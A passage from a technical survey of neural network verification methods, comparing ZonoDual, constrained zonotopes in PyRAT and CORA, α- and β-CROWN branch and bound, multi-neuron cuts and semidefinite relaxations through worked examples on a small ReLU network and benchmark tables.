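| 5 × 200 | 0.015 | 29.2%, 2 s | 33.2%, 8 s | 41.8%, 28 s | 69.0%, 224 s | 77.4%, 86 s |
| 8 × 200 | 0.015 | 25.9%, 6 s | 27.4%, 17 s | 29.7%, 26 s | 62.4%, 395 s | 73.5%, 95 s |
| ConvSmall | 0.12 | 15.8%, 3 s | 16.6%, 6 s | 52.6%, 38 s | 59.8%, 42 s | 72.7%, 7 s |

The first four networks are fully connected, and the labels give their depth and width. On ConvSmall, a small convolutional network, ZonoDual proves 52.6% of the images robust, compared with 16.6% for BDD+. On the fully connected networks, its gain over BDD+ is less than 9 percentage points with five layers and less than 3 with eight. One possible reason is that DeepZ's zonotopes get looser with every layer, so those in the late layers of a deep network exclude few of the harmful combinations.

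PRIMA proved more on every network. It took roughly 7 to 16 times as long as ZonoDual on the fully connected ones, but on ConvSmall the times are almost the same, 42 and 38 seconds. β-CROWN proved the most throughout, and on ConvSmall it needed only 7 seconds. (The borrowed times come from different hardware, so small differences mean little.)

β-CROWN's lead does not show that its individual bounds are tighter, because it can also split the problem into cases. In principle ZonoDual could do the same. Jordan and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, since branch and bound may need millions of bounds and β-CROWN computes each one very quickly. At one second per bound, a million cases would take more than 11 days on one machine, unless it could process many at once. ZonoDual would have to save a great many splits to make up for that.

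### Limits

The MIPs that tighten the final bound cannot run on a GPU. Small ones are usually quick, but Jordan and colleagues do not expect the approach to scale as well to very large image classifiers as methods that run entirely on the GPU. A faster way to get tight bounds for networks with one hidden layer would help, because each block is such a network. Semidefinite relaxations can provide tight bounds, but in 2022 they were too slow for blocks of the size ZonoDual needs.

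Even the ascent on pairs slows down as the number of generators grows. The tests did not use order reduction, which could probably shorten their times. The exact MIP encoding and the corner search for pairs both need piecewise linear activation functions, so a network with sigmoid or tanh activations would require different solvers.

The approximate solvers that Jordan and colleagues tried during the ascent did not lead to good multipliers. This includes L-BFGS, a general optimiser that estimates curvature from past gradients. The supergradient argument from dual ascent suggests why. Suppose the approximate copies zA and zB give a penalised objective that is δ above its true minimum g(ρ). For any other multipliers ρ′, we then know only that

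g(ρ′) ≤ g(ρ) + δ + (zA - zB)·(ρ′ - ρ).

If ρ′ improves the bound by more than δ, the product on the right must be positive, and a short step along zA - zB moves towards ρ′. If the improvement is smaller than δ, the step may point away from ρ′. The errors of all the blocks add up to δ, so even a modest error in each can make the direction useless long before the multipliers are good. An approximate minimum is also too high to serve as a lower bound, so the verifier would need a separate safe evaluation before it could report a bound.

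### Later work

No independent reproduction or direct extension of ZonoDual appears to have been published. Froese and colleagues list it among heuristic verifiers but do not test it, so the evidence for its performance still comes from the original paper. The closest later methods drop the layer-by-layer decomposition and add linear constraints to the zonotope. PyRAT, the verifier that Lemesle and colleagues describe, bounds the constrained zonotope with a Lagrangian dual, while *Out of the Shadows* (2025) uses a fast approximation.

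## Bounding a zonotope with added constraints

ZonoDual combines DeepZ's zonotopes with boxes from interval arithmetic. A verifier can also cut a zonotope down with more general linear inequalities and then use multipliers to bound what is left. The cut produces a *constrained zonotope*, the set

{c + Ey : every entry of y lies in [-1, 1], and Ay ≤ b}.

Each row of A, together with the matching entry of b, is one inequality on the noise symbols. (This b has nothing to do with the network's biases.)

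Scott and colleagues introduced these sets in 2016 with equations instead of inequalities, and *Sparsity-Promoting Reachability Analysis and Optimization of Constrained Zonotopes* (2025) uses that form. The two forms are equivalent because adding a noise symbol turns an inequality into an equation. For example, y1 ≤ 0 becomes y1 = -0.5 + 0.5s, where s is a new symbol in [-1, 1].

With enough constraints, a constrained zonotope can represent any bounded convex polytope, so it need not be symmetric about its centre. An affine layer changes only c and E. To keep only the points z with h·z ≤ t, we add one constraint, (hE)y ≤ t - h·c.

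The constraints can come from several places. In the running network, with the noise symbols from DeepZ:

- A ReLU's output is never negative and never below its input, so a verifier can add a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z for every unstable neuron. The constraint a1 ≥ 0 becomes -0.5ε1 - 0.5ε2 - 0.5ε3 ≤ 0.5.
- A case split fixes the sign of a pre-activation. The case z1 ≤ 0 becomes ε1 + ε2 ≤ 0.
- A verifier that is looking for counterexamples can assume that the output is unsafe. The assumption f ≤ 0 becomes -ε1 - 0.5ε3 - 0.5ε4 ≤ -1.5.

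The formula for the range of a zonotope sets every noise symbol to -1 or 1 independently, and the constraints may forbid that choice. DeepZ's lower bound of -1 on a1 + a2 requires ε1 = ε3 = ε4 = -1. Since the sum is negative there, at least one activation is negative, which the constraints rule out. With the constraints, finding each end of the exact range takes a linear program. Even checking whether the set is empty takes one, as *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (2022) points out.

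### The dual bound

Suppose we want a lower bound on β + α·y over all permitted y. Give each inequality a multiplier that is at least 0, and let ν be the vector of multipliers. At a permitted y, every entry of Ay - b is at most 0, so adding ν·(Ay - b) cannot raise the objective:

β + α·y ≥ β + α·y + ν·(Ay - b) = β - ν·b + (α + Aᵀν)·y.

Now drop the inequalities and let y range over the whole box [-1, 1]^m. The old formula applies again, and the minimum of the right-hand side is

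β - ν·b - ‖α + Aᵀν‖₁.

This is a valid lower bound for every ν ≥ 0. Setting ν = 0 gives the range of the zonotope without constraints. For an upper bound, we apply the same formula to -β - α·y and change the sign of the result.

In the running network, a1 + a2 = 1 + ε1 + 0.5ε3 + 0.5ε4, so β = 1 and α = (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5). We add the constraints a1 ≥ 0 and a2 ≥ 0, whose rows are (-0.5, -0.5, -0.5, 0) and (-0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5), each with right-hand side 0.5.

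| ν | ν·b | ‖α + Aᵀν‖₁ | Lower bound on a1 + a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | -1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | -0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | -3 |

At ν = (1, 1), all the noise symbols cancel and the bound is 0, which is exact. This proves that a1 + a2 + 0.5 is positive, which DeepZ could not do.

However, the upper bound stays at 3. At ε1 = ε3 = ε4 = 1 and ε2 = 0, both pre-activations are 1 and both activations are 1.5, which satisfies a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. These constraints cut DeepZ's parallelogram down to the triangle relaxation, which has the same upper side. So the lower bound on f is still -0.5, and the property remains unproved.

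Since the problem is a linear program, the best multipliers give the exact minimum whenever the constrained set is nonempty. If the set is empty, the dual bound can grow without limit. A verifier can therefore discard a case if -ν·b - ‖Aᵀν‖₁ is positive for some ν ≥ 0, because then no y satisfies the constraints. For example, by Ehlers's argument, a counterexample in the running network needs x1 ≥ 0.5. With multipliers 1, 0.5 and 0.5 on the constraints -ε1 ≤ -0.5, z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, the noise symbols cancel and the expression equals 0.5, so no counterexample has both neurons inactive.

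### PyRAT's constraints and multipliers

In PyRAT, Lemesle and colleagues keep DeepZ's approximation of the ReLU and add the constraints a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z for each unstable neuron. A layer with 500 unstable neurons adds 1,000 constraints, which still apply in all later layers.

General solvers struggle with so many constraints, and their rounding errors can make a bound invalid. PyRAT avoids both problems with the dual. It uses a gradient method such as Adam to search for good multipliers, and any nonnegative multipliers it stops at give a valid bound. Only the final evaluation of the formula needs careful rounding. (Lemesle and colleagues write the constraints as Ay + b ≥ 0, so some signs in their formula differ from those above.)

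The supergradient for ν is Ay* - b, where y* is a minimiser over the box. At ν = (0, 0) in the running network, y* has ε1 = ε3 = ε4 = -1, and ε2 can take any value. If the program returns ε2 = 0, the supergradient is (0.5, 0.5), and one update with step size 2 moves ν to (1, 1).

Lemesle and colleagues compared plain and constrained zonotopes on three benchmarks from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. Without any splitting, the numbers of properties proved and the total times were:

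| Benchmark | Properties | Zonotopes | Constrained zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 3, 12 s | 10, 52 s |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 4, 27 s | 42, 137 s |
| CIFAR-100, medium network | 100 | 0, 100 s | 8, 262 s |

The constraints help, but they make each analysis slower, so they save time overall only if they avoid enough analyses. On a small network that detects failures in the mooring lines of offshore platforms, PyRAT split the input box until it had proved four properties. It needed 14,124 analyses with plain zonotopes and only 4,576 with constrained ones, but the constrained version took 140 seconds and the plain version 95. On ACAS Xu, where the properties are harder, constrained zonotopes with input splitting proved 138 properties in 2,921 seconds, while plain ones proved 133 in 3,377 seconds.

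PyRAT can also split on the sign of a pre-activation z. In one case it adds the constraint z ≤ 0 and replaces the activation with 0, and in the other it adds z ≥ 0 and replaces the activation with z. (Lemesle and colleagues write the first constraint as a < 0, which no ReLU output satisfies, so they must mean the pre-activation.) Splitting proves the property for the running network, as it did with star sets. On CIFAR-100, splitting raised the number of proofs from 8 to 32.

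### Exact steps for one multiplier

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) uses the same dual, with inputs in place of noise symbols, to bound linear functions over an input box with linear constraints. If there is only one constraint, we can find the best ν exactly instead of taking gradient steps. The bound is concave and piecewise linear in ν, with breakpoints where an entry of α + Aᵀν is zero, so we can sort the breakpoints and find the one where the slope stops being positive.

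For example, minimising 2y1 + y2 subject to y1 + y2 ≥ 0, with y1 and y2 in [-1, 1], gives the dual function -|2 - ν| - |1 - ν|. It rises from -3 at ν = 0 to -1 at ν = 1, stays there until ν = 2, and then falls. The constrained minimum is also -1, at y = (-1, 1).

When there are several constraints, Zhou and colleagues apply this step to one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds. The average errors were similar, at 0.00085 and 0.0007 respectively.

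This method can get stuck because the dual function has kinks. In the running network at ν = (0, 0), raising either multiplier alone to any value up to 1 leaves the bound at -1, and raising it further lowers the bound. Only raising both together improves the bound. Zhou and colleagues' rule picks the start of the flat stretch, so it would leave both multipliers at zero.

### Shrinking the input set with the specification

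The constraint f ≤ 0 can prove more than the ReLU constraints do. *Out of the Shadows* describes how the CORA toolbox uses it to discard inputs that are already known to be safe. The input set and DeepZ's output set share the noise symbols of the input, so an inequality on the output is also an inequality on the input:

1. Run DeepZ on the current input set and write the output in terms of the noise symbols. For the running network, f = 1.5 - ε1 - 0.5ε3 - 0.5ε4.
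2. Assume that the output is unsafe, so f ≤ 0. This gives ε1 ≥ 1.5 - 0.5ε3 - 0.5ε4.
3. Replace the symbols that came from ReLU errors with their most permissive values. Here ε3 = ε4 = 1 gives ε1 ≥ 0.5.
4. Enclose the remaining inputs in a smaller box and return to step 1. Stop if the new output set contains no unsafe value.

In step 4, x1 now lies in [0.5, 1] and x2 still lies in [-1, 1]. Both pre-activations range over [-0.5, 2], so λ = 0.8 and μ = 0.2. DeepZ then gives

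a1 + a2 = 1.6 + 0.4ε1 + 0.2ε3 + 0.2ε4 ≤ 2.4,

and f is at least 0.1 on the smaller box. No unsafe input remains, so f is positive on the whole original box. (The bound of 0.1 applies only to the smaller box. Elsewhere, step 2 shows only that f is positive.)

This is Ehlers's proof with zonotopes in place of linear programs. It works only because DeepZ runs again on the smaller box, which narrows the pre-activation ranges and so reduces the error at each ReLU. If we only added f ≤ 0 to the original constrained zonotope, the point where both activations are 1.5 would still satisfy every constraint. Zhou and colleagues use the same idea with back-substitution. Given f ≤ 0, DeepPoly's inequality f ≥ 0.5 - x1 also leaves only the inputs with x1 ≥ 0.5.

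If the proof fails, CORA uses the same noise symbols to look for a counterexample. It finds the corner of the output zonotope that lies farthest in the unsafe direction and runs the network on the corresponding input. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would pick the safest corner.) In the running example, this input is (1, 0), which is not a counterexample because f is 0.5 there.

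CORA combines the refinement with splitting. *Out of the Shadows* compares CORA with and without the refinement on eight benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2024, averaging results only over the instances that both versions settled.

| Benchmark | Average subproblems, without → with | Average time, without → with | Settled, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 1,611 → 652 | 0.7 → 0.8 s | 99.5% → 99.5% |
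| Machine maintenance | 3.5 → 1.5 | 8.6 → 0.1 s | 100% → 100% |
| Image classification (cora) | 3.5 → 1 | 4.9 → 0.1 s | 40.0% → 81.1% |
| Distribution shift | 65 → 6 | 0.6 → 0.2 s | 98.6% → 98.6% |
| Aircraft taxiing (LinearizeNN) | 38 → 32 | 0.4 → 0.7 s | 100% → 100% |
| Image classification (metaroom) | 18.8 → 18.5 | 7.6 → 1.1 s | 93.0% → 97.0% |
| Sentence classification | 4,402 → 1,529 | 1.6 → 0.3 s | 80.8% → 89.2% |
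| Lattice networks | 118 → 111 | 18.7 → 36.1 s | 100% → 100% |

Refinement reduced the number of subproblems on every benchmark, but it increased the average time on the three benchmarks with five inputs or fewer, where splitting the input box already works well. It settled 168 more instances in total, 13 with proofs and 155 with counterexamples, so it raised the success rate mainly by making unsafe inputs easier to find. With refinement, CORA matched the best of five leading tools on four of the eight benchmarks.

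Kranzlmüller and colleagues reuse the method to train barrier certificates. One condition on the certificate applies only where its output is zero, so they constrain the output from both sides and discard all other states. Whether training succeeds can depend on the quality of this enclosure. On a problem with exponential dynamics, training never succeeded with one round of refinement and eight splits, but with two rounds it succeeded in nine of ten runs for their deepest network.

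### Fast and exact ranges

To shrink the box in step 4, CORA needs a range for each noise symbol under the constraints. It solves each inequality for one symbol at a time, with the other symbols set to their most permissive values, rather than solving two linear programs per symbol. For instance, if y1 + 0.5·y2 ≤ 0, then y1 is at most 0.5, because 0.5·y2 is at least -0.5. CORA makes up to four passes, each starting from the ranges found in the previous pass.

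The formula in *Out of the Shadows* has a sign that conflicts with the paper's notation. Taken literally, it would turn the constraint y1 - y2 ≤ 0 into the bound y1 ≤ -1, which excludes the allowed point y1 = y2 = 1. The correct bound is y1 ≤ 1.

For a single constraint, the fast method gives the exact range of each symbol, as Zhou and colleagues prove for the equivalent problem with inputs. When constraints interact, its bounds can be much looser than the exact range. Suppose both hidden neurons of the running network are inactive, so that ε1 + ε2 ≤ 0 and ε1 - ε2 ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives ε1 ≤ 0. But each inequality alone allows ε1 = 1 for some ε2, so the fast method leaves both symbols in [-1, 1], however many passes it makes. The dual with ν = (0.5, 0.5) gives ε1 ≤ 0 immediately.

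*Out of the Shadows* compares fast ranges with exact ones from linear programs on 45 ACAS Xu instances:

| Ranges | Instances proved | Average subproblems | Average time | Longest iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 45 | 277.0 | 823.3 s | 171.6 s |
| Fast | 45 | 277.6 | 1.0 s | 0.1 s |

This test ran without a time limit because the exact version could not finish any instance within the usual one. Exact ranges saved less than one subproblem per instance on average and took about 800 times as long. Still, the test covers only one property on networks with five inputs, and its exact version used linear programs instead of a faster dual method such as PyRAT's.

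Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that more precise bounds can be worth computing on harder problems. They compare relaxed clipping, which shrinks the input box, with complete clipping, which also uses the dual to tighten the bounds on individual neurons. On ACAS Xu, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems from 2.6 million to 1.5 million but took slightly longer, 169 seconds instead of 150. On the hardest of three stability problems for neural network controllers, complete clipping finished in about 29 hours, while relaxed clipping did not finish in three days.

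### How this differs from ZonoDual

PyRAT and ZonoDual both combine zonotopes with multipliers, but the multipliers serve different purposes. PyRAT first uses DeepZ to replace each ReLU with a linear approximation. Its multipliers then enforce inequalities on the noise symbols, so they must be nonnegative. Evaluating the bound for given multipliers takes only matrix products and a sum of absolute values. With the constraints a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, the best possible bound equals that of the linear program that uses the triangle relaxation of each ReLU over the same pre-activation ranges. PyRAT therefore needs narrower ranges, case splits or other constraints to get a tighter bound.

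In ZonoDual, the multipliers penalise differences between two copies of a layer and can be positive or negative. Jordan and colleagues keep every ReLU exact inside its layer's problem, so the bound can exceed the linear program's, but each evaluation is much harder. On the running network, ZonoDual's bound is 0.5, while PyRAT's dual bound stays at -0.5 until a split removes the error at the ReLUs.

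## Choosing among tighter relaxations and branch and bound

If a bound is still negative, as PyRAT's is on the running network, a verifier can split the problem into cases or add constraints that the triangle relaxation leaves out. Most leading tools do both and differ mainly in how long they spend on one bound before splitting.

### Adjusting the slopes

DeepPoly and CROWN use a fixed rule to choose the lower line of each unstable ReLU. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made the slope of that line adjustable. Any slope α in [0, 1] gives a valid bound, and their method, α-CROWN, raises the bound by gradient ascent on the slopes without adding constraints to the problem.

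The property that DeepPoly could not prove, that a1 + a2 - x1 + 0.5 is positive, shows what this achieves. With slopes α1 and α2, the expression is at least

(α1 + α2 - 1)x1 + (α1 - α2)x2 + 0.5,

and the minimum of this over the square is

0.5 - |α1 + α2 - 1| - |α1 - α2|.

With both slopes at 0.5 the bound is 0.5, the exact value that the Lagrangian dual also reached.

α-CROWN doesn't improve the bound for f, because that bound depends only on the upper lines. In a deeper network, α-CROWN can also adjust the slopes used to compute the intermediate bounds. This can narrow the ranges and make the triangles thinner, which can raise the final bound above that of the linear program with the original ranges. Each step takes about one backward pass plus its gradient.

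### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound repeats a short loop, which Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, describe for ReLU networks:

1. Bound the current problem. If the bound proves the property, this case is finished.
2. Otherwise, run the network on the input that the relaxation suggests. If it is a real counterexample, the property is false. If not, choose an unstable neuron and split on the sign of its pre-activation.
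3. Return to step 1 with each of the two new cases.

On the running network, we can split on z1 first. If z1 ≤ 0, then a1 = 0 and a2 is at most 2, so f is at least 0.5. If z1 ≥ 0, then a1 = z1, but the second neuron still needs its triangle, and

f ≥ 1.5 - 1.5·x1 - 0.5·x2 ≥ -0.5.

This case is no better than the original problem, so we split it on z2. Then a1 + a2 is at most 2 for either sign of z2, as with the star sets. All three remaining cases give f ≥ 0.5, so the property holds.

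A split does two things. It makes a ReLU linear, and it rules out part of the input region. The proof above needed only the first. To use the second as well, β-CROWN gives each split a multiplier. Suppose the verifier has to bound 0.5 + a1 - z1 in the case z1 ≤ 0. There a1 = 0, which leaves 0.5 - x1 - x2, and over the whole square this can be as low as -1.5. But the minimum is at (1, 1), where z1 = 2, so the point does not belong to the case. Adding β·z1 with β ≥ 0 cannot raise the objective where z1 ≤ 0, and it gives the bound

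0.5 - 2|1 - β|,

which equals 0.5 at β = 1. (A lower line of slope 1 would prove this property without any split. The example only shows the arithmetic.)

This is the same weak duality that PyRAT uses for its constraints. In a deeper network, each β changes one coefficient in the backward pass, so a step takes hardly longer than in α-CROWN. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that with the best α and β, the bound equals the one from the linear program with the triangle relaxation and all the split constraints, when both use the same intermediate bounds.

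The order of the splits matters a great deal. Verifiers usually estimate the effect of a split without bounding the new cases. Fukuda and colleagues explain that this is possible because the dual objective is a sum with one term per neuron, and the verifier has already computed these terms. BaDNB, the complete verifier that De Palma and colleagues built on Lagrangian decomposition, uses such estimates only to shortlist neurons. It then computes a quick bound for both cases of each shortlisted neuron and chooses the best neuron to split.

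A verifier can also split on quantities other than pre-activations. SABRE, a tool by Fukuda and colleagues, compares two runs of a network and splits on the sign of the difference d between two corresponding pre-activations. If d is positive, the difference between the activations can be anywhere from 0 to d. Splitting therefore leaves some error, and SABRE remains incomplete.

### Cuts over a neuron's inputs

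The triangle describes a ReLU using only its pre-activation. Anderson and colleagues' relaxation looks one step further back, at the separate inputs that make up the pre-activation. Let z = b + Σ wᵢvᵢ, and let each term wᵢvᵢ range over [pᵢ, qᵢ]. With the variable δ from the mixed-integer encoding, now free to take any value in [0, 1], the relaxation has one constraint for every set I of inputs:

a ≤ Σ_{i in I} (wᵢvᵢ - (1 - δ)pᵢ) + δ(b + Σ_{i not in I} qᵢ).

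At δ = 1, the right-hand side is z with some terms replaced by their maxima, so it is at least z. At δ = 0, it is a sum of nonnegative numbers. The constraint therefore holds for both states of the ReLU. Choosing I to be empty or to contain every input gives the two upper limits of the earlier encoding, which together give the upper line of the triangle. The other choices of I give new constraints.

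For a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), taking only x2 into I gives a1 ≤ 1 + x2, because δ cancels. For a2 = ReLU(x1 - x2), the same choice gives a2 ≤ 1 - x2. Adding them up,

a1 + a2 ≤ 2,

so f is at least 0.5. Two cuts, each about a single neuron, prove the property without a split or a joint constraint. At the input (1, 0), where the triangles allow both activations to be 1.5, the cuts limit each to 1.

A neuron with n inputs has 2^n such constraints, so no verifier can list them all for a real network. But finding the one that a given point violates most takes time roughly proportional to n. The active set method starts with the triangle relaxation, improves the multipliers for a while, adds the most violated constraint for each neuron, and then resumes improving the multipliers. In Jordan and colleagues' tests, it took six to seven times as long per output as the proximal method. The constraints also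 treat a neuron's inputs as a box, which is right for the first layer here but ignores the dependence among the activations that later layers take as inputs.

### Joint constraints on several neurons

A joint constraint limits several ReLUs of a layer at once. For the running network, the useful one is again a1 + a2 ≤ 2, which holds because the pre-activations lie in the diamond.

Over the box [-2, 2] × [-2, 2], a joint constraint cannot improve on separate constraints for each ReLU. The point (z1, a1) can be anywhere on the first ReLU's graph regardless of (z2, a2), so the possible combinations form a product of two sets. The convex hull of a product is the product of the convex hulls, which here are two separate triangles. The benefit of a joint constraint is therefore limited by the information available about how the pre-activations vary together.

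PRIMA therefore begins by bounding sums and differences of the pre-activations in a small group. For two neurons, it bounds z1, z2, z1 + z2 and z1 - z2, which is enough to recover the diamond. It then computes constraints that enclose the group's activations over this set and passes them to a solver. A group of k neurons has up to 2^k combinations of signs, so groups must be small, but a layer has many of them. On the fully connected MNIST networks mentioned earlier, PRIMA needed several minutes per image.

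Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute joint constraints for only two or three neurons at a time. A score like those that guide case splits selects the neurons. Their constraints start from the lines of the single-neuron relaxation. With upper lines of slope 0.5, one of them has the form

(a1 - 0.5·z1) + (a2 - 0.5·z2) ≤ d,

and the task is to find the smallest d that they can prove. They do this by bounding the left-hand side for every combination of signs and keeping the weakest result. In the running network, the left-hand side equals x1 if both neurons are active, x2 if only the first is, -x2 if only the second is, and -x1 if neither is. None of these exceeds 1, so d = 1. It follows that a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2, while the triangles alone give d = 2. The four cases serve only to derive the constraint, which then holds in the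 whole problem and in any later split.

The number of constraints of this form grows quickly, from 4 for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four. (Shmuel and Katz's printed formula for the upper line divides by u + l instead of u - l, which for the running network would mean dividing by zero.)

They added the method to Marabou, an exact solver, but used it only for the first round of bounds, after which Marabou goes back to DeepPoly. They compared three versions on fully connected MNIST classifiers, with a limit of 235 minutes per query on a two-core machine. The last column is for the version that applies joint constraints to nearly all unstable neurons. Each entry gives the number of queries solved and their average time.

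| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | Selected neurons | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97, 129 s | 100, 67 s | 40, 5,003 s |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33, 501 s | 98, 294 s | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26, 16 s | 29, 1,321 s | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18, 6,742 s | 18, 6,138 s | 0 |
| ReLU, product and softmax | 36 | 10, 46 s | 29, 54 s | 36, 6,485 s |
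| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18, 19 s | 27, 22 s | 18, 50 s |

In total, the selective version solved 301 queries, DeepPoly 202 and the exhaustive version 94. Of the selective version's 99-query lead over DeepPoly, 65 came from one network, which has eight layers of 100 neurons. The times are hard to compare because each average covers a different set of solved queries, but the results are still a good reason to be selective. Treating nearly all the neurons was worthwhile on only one network, where each query took about two hours.

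### Semidefinite relaxations

Three conditions describe the ReLU a = max(0, z) exactly: a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a - z) = 0. The last contains products of variables. A semidefinite relaxation replaces each product with a new variable, arranges these in a matrix, and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite. This guarantees that the square of any linear combination of the original variables, computed using the new variables, is nonnegative.

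We can work out the bound for the running network by hand. Let tᵢ = aᵢ - zᵢ/2. The third condition then says that tᵢ² = zᵢ²/4, and so

t1² + t2² = (z1² + z2²)/4 = (x1² + x2²)/2 ≤ 1.

Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 1 have a sum of at most √2. Since a1 + a2 = x1 + t1 + t2, this gives a1 + a2 ≤ 1 + √2, so f is at least 1.5 - √2, or about 0.086. That proves the property, though the bound is still below the true minimum of 0.5.

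The semidefinite relaxation cannot improve on 0.086 because it constrains products only on average. It allows x1 = 1 with x2 equal to 1 half of the time and -1 the other half, a1 = 1.207 + 0.5·x2, and a2 = 1.207 - 0.5·x2, since these values satisfy all the conditions on average.

General solvers for such problems take time that grows with the cube of the number of neurons in every iteration. SDP-CROWN, which Chiu, Chen and colleagues presented in 2025, avoids this by keeping only one consequence of the semidefinite constraint: a limit on the Euclidean length of a layer's pre-activation vector. In the running network, z1² + z2² is at most 4. Now take any λ > 0. Since |z|/2 ≤ λz²/2 + 1/(8λ) for every z,

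a1 + a2 - x1 = (|z1| + |z2|)/2 ≤ 2λ + 1/(4λ).

With λ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 1.5, so f ≥ 0. The best value, λ = √2/4, lowers the right-hand side to √2 and gives the same bound of 0.086 as before. Any positive λ gives a valid bound, and gradient steps can improve it, as with the multipliers of a dual problem. SDP-CROWN needs only one such parameter per layer and has been run on networks with up to 65,000 neurons. It is most useful for l2 perturbations, where the input region is a ball. For n neurons, the joint bound can be tighter than separate ones by a factor of up to √n.

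Another approach is to strengthen the semidefinite relaxation. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, study the doubly nonnegative relaxation, which splits each pre-activation z into two nonnegative parts, a and a - z, and requires the product of any two nonnegative quantities to be nonnegative. This excludes the mixture above, where a1 - z1 equals 0.207 - 0.5·x2 and its product with 1 + x2 averages -0.293, although both factors are nonnegative in the real network. The doubly nonnegative bound on f is therefore higher than 0.086.

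Zhang and colleagues tested the relaxation on very small random networks, with two inputs and either one hidden layer or several layers of four neurons. It was exact in all but two instances. To save time, they wrote the relaxation's matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has two columns, so the number of unknowns grows in proportion to the number of neurons instead of its square. This version found the best value of the relaxation in 84% to 100% of the queries, depending on the architecture. In a separate speed test, the standard solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 layers of 11 neurons, while the factored version's running time grew much more slowly than the standard solver's.

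The factored problem is not convex, however, so its solver can stop at a value above the minimum, and such a value is not a lower bound. A second computation must certify the value before it can be used as a bound. In Zhang and colleagues' work, this certification takes about as long as solving the original semidefinite program, so the reported scaling applies to finding a candidate bound but not to proving it.

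The table sets the methods side by side on the running network.

| Method | What it adds to the triangles | Work per bound | Bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | Nothing | One backward pass | -0.5 |
| α-CROWN | Adjustable lower slopes | Tens of passes | -0.5 |
| β-CROWN, two splits | The sign of a pre-activation, with a multiplier | As α-CROWN, for each case | 0.5 |
| Active sets | Limits based on subsets of a neuron's inputs | Dual ascent and a search for violated cuts | 0.5 |
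| PRIMA | Inequalities over small groups of neurons | Many small convex hulls, then a solver | 0.5 |
| Semidefinite program | Conditions on products of variables | Cubic in the number of neurons, per iteration | 0.086 |
| SDP-CROWN | A limit on the length of each layer's vector | Close to α-CROWN | 0.086 |

### What no convex relaxation can do

Designing a better network cannot always remove these gaps. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) shows that for some simple functions, such as the larger of two numbers, the triangle relaxation of any ReLU network is inexact on some input box. For example, Bollig's network computes the larger of two numbers as ReLU(x1 - x2) + x2. With both inputs in [0, 1], the triangle relaxation allows outputs up to (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5, while the true maximum is 1.

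Joint constraints on several neurons remove this error but have their own limit. For example, a network with one input x in [-1, 1] can have first-layer neurons a1 = ReLU(x) and a2 = ReLU(-x) and output a1 - ReLU(a1 - a2). At most one of a1 and a2 is positive, so the output is always 0. Any convex set that encloses the reachable values of (x, a1, a2) contains (1, 1, 0) and (-1, 0, 1), so it also contains their midpoint (0, 0.5, 0.5), where the output is 0.5. The verifier therefore cannot exclude this value, however many joint convex constraints it adds to the first layer.

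Treating both layers together would solve this example. But Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) that, for any fixed number of neurons and layers treated together, the relaxation is inexact for some network. They also show that dividing the input region into suitable convex pieces restores exactness. In the example, splitting at x = 0 is enough. Some splitting is therefore unavoidable in general, and the practical question is how much to rely on it.

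### Many quick bounds or fewer tight ones

Each level of splits can double the number of cases, so in a balanced tree, a bound that takes 64 times as long to compute has to save six levels of splits to match the total running time of the faster bound. A tight relaxation sometimes saves far more than that, but quick relaxations also benefit from GPUs, which can process thousands of cases at once if each needs only a few backward passes.

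BaDNB and β-CROWN both follow this design, which had already beaten Gurobi's tighter bounds in tests by De Palma and colleagues. On the base network from those tests, Wang and colleagues reported in 2021 that β-CROWN averaged about 118 seconds and 208,000 cases, while BaDNB averaged 309 seconds and 38,000 cases. A verifier with active sets needed only 12,000 cases but took 382 seconds. It also used an older rule for choosing splits, so its times do not reflect the bounds alone.

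Tighter bounds are worth computing when the extra precision takes very little time. Standard verifiers compute a linear bound on the output and then evaluate it over a box around the region of interest. For control problems whose regions are not boxes, *Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) keeps the linear bound but optimises it over the exact region with a few small linear programs. In one spacecraft docking problem, the proof required a negative upper bound. The bound was +23.1 over the box and -0.82 over the exact region, so the proof succeeded without a split. On the paper's hardest region, the method reduced branching by a factor of 47. The linear programs take little time because these problems have few inputs and only the final bound is optimised. Solving one for every hidden neuron would take much longer.

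### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP gives the best available comparison, because the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal price. A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for each wrong answer. The organisers then rescale each benchmark's scores so that the best tool gets 100.

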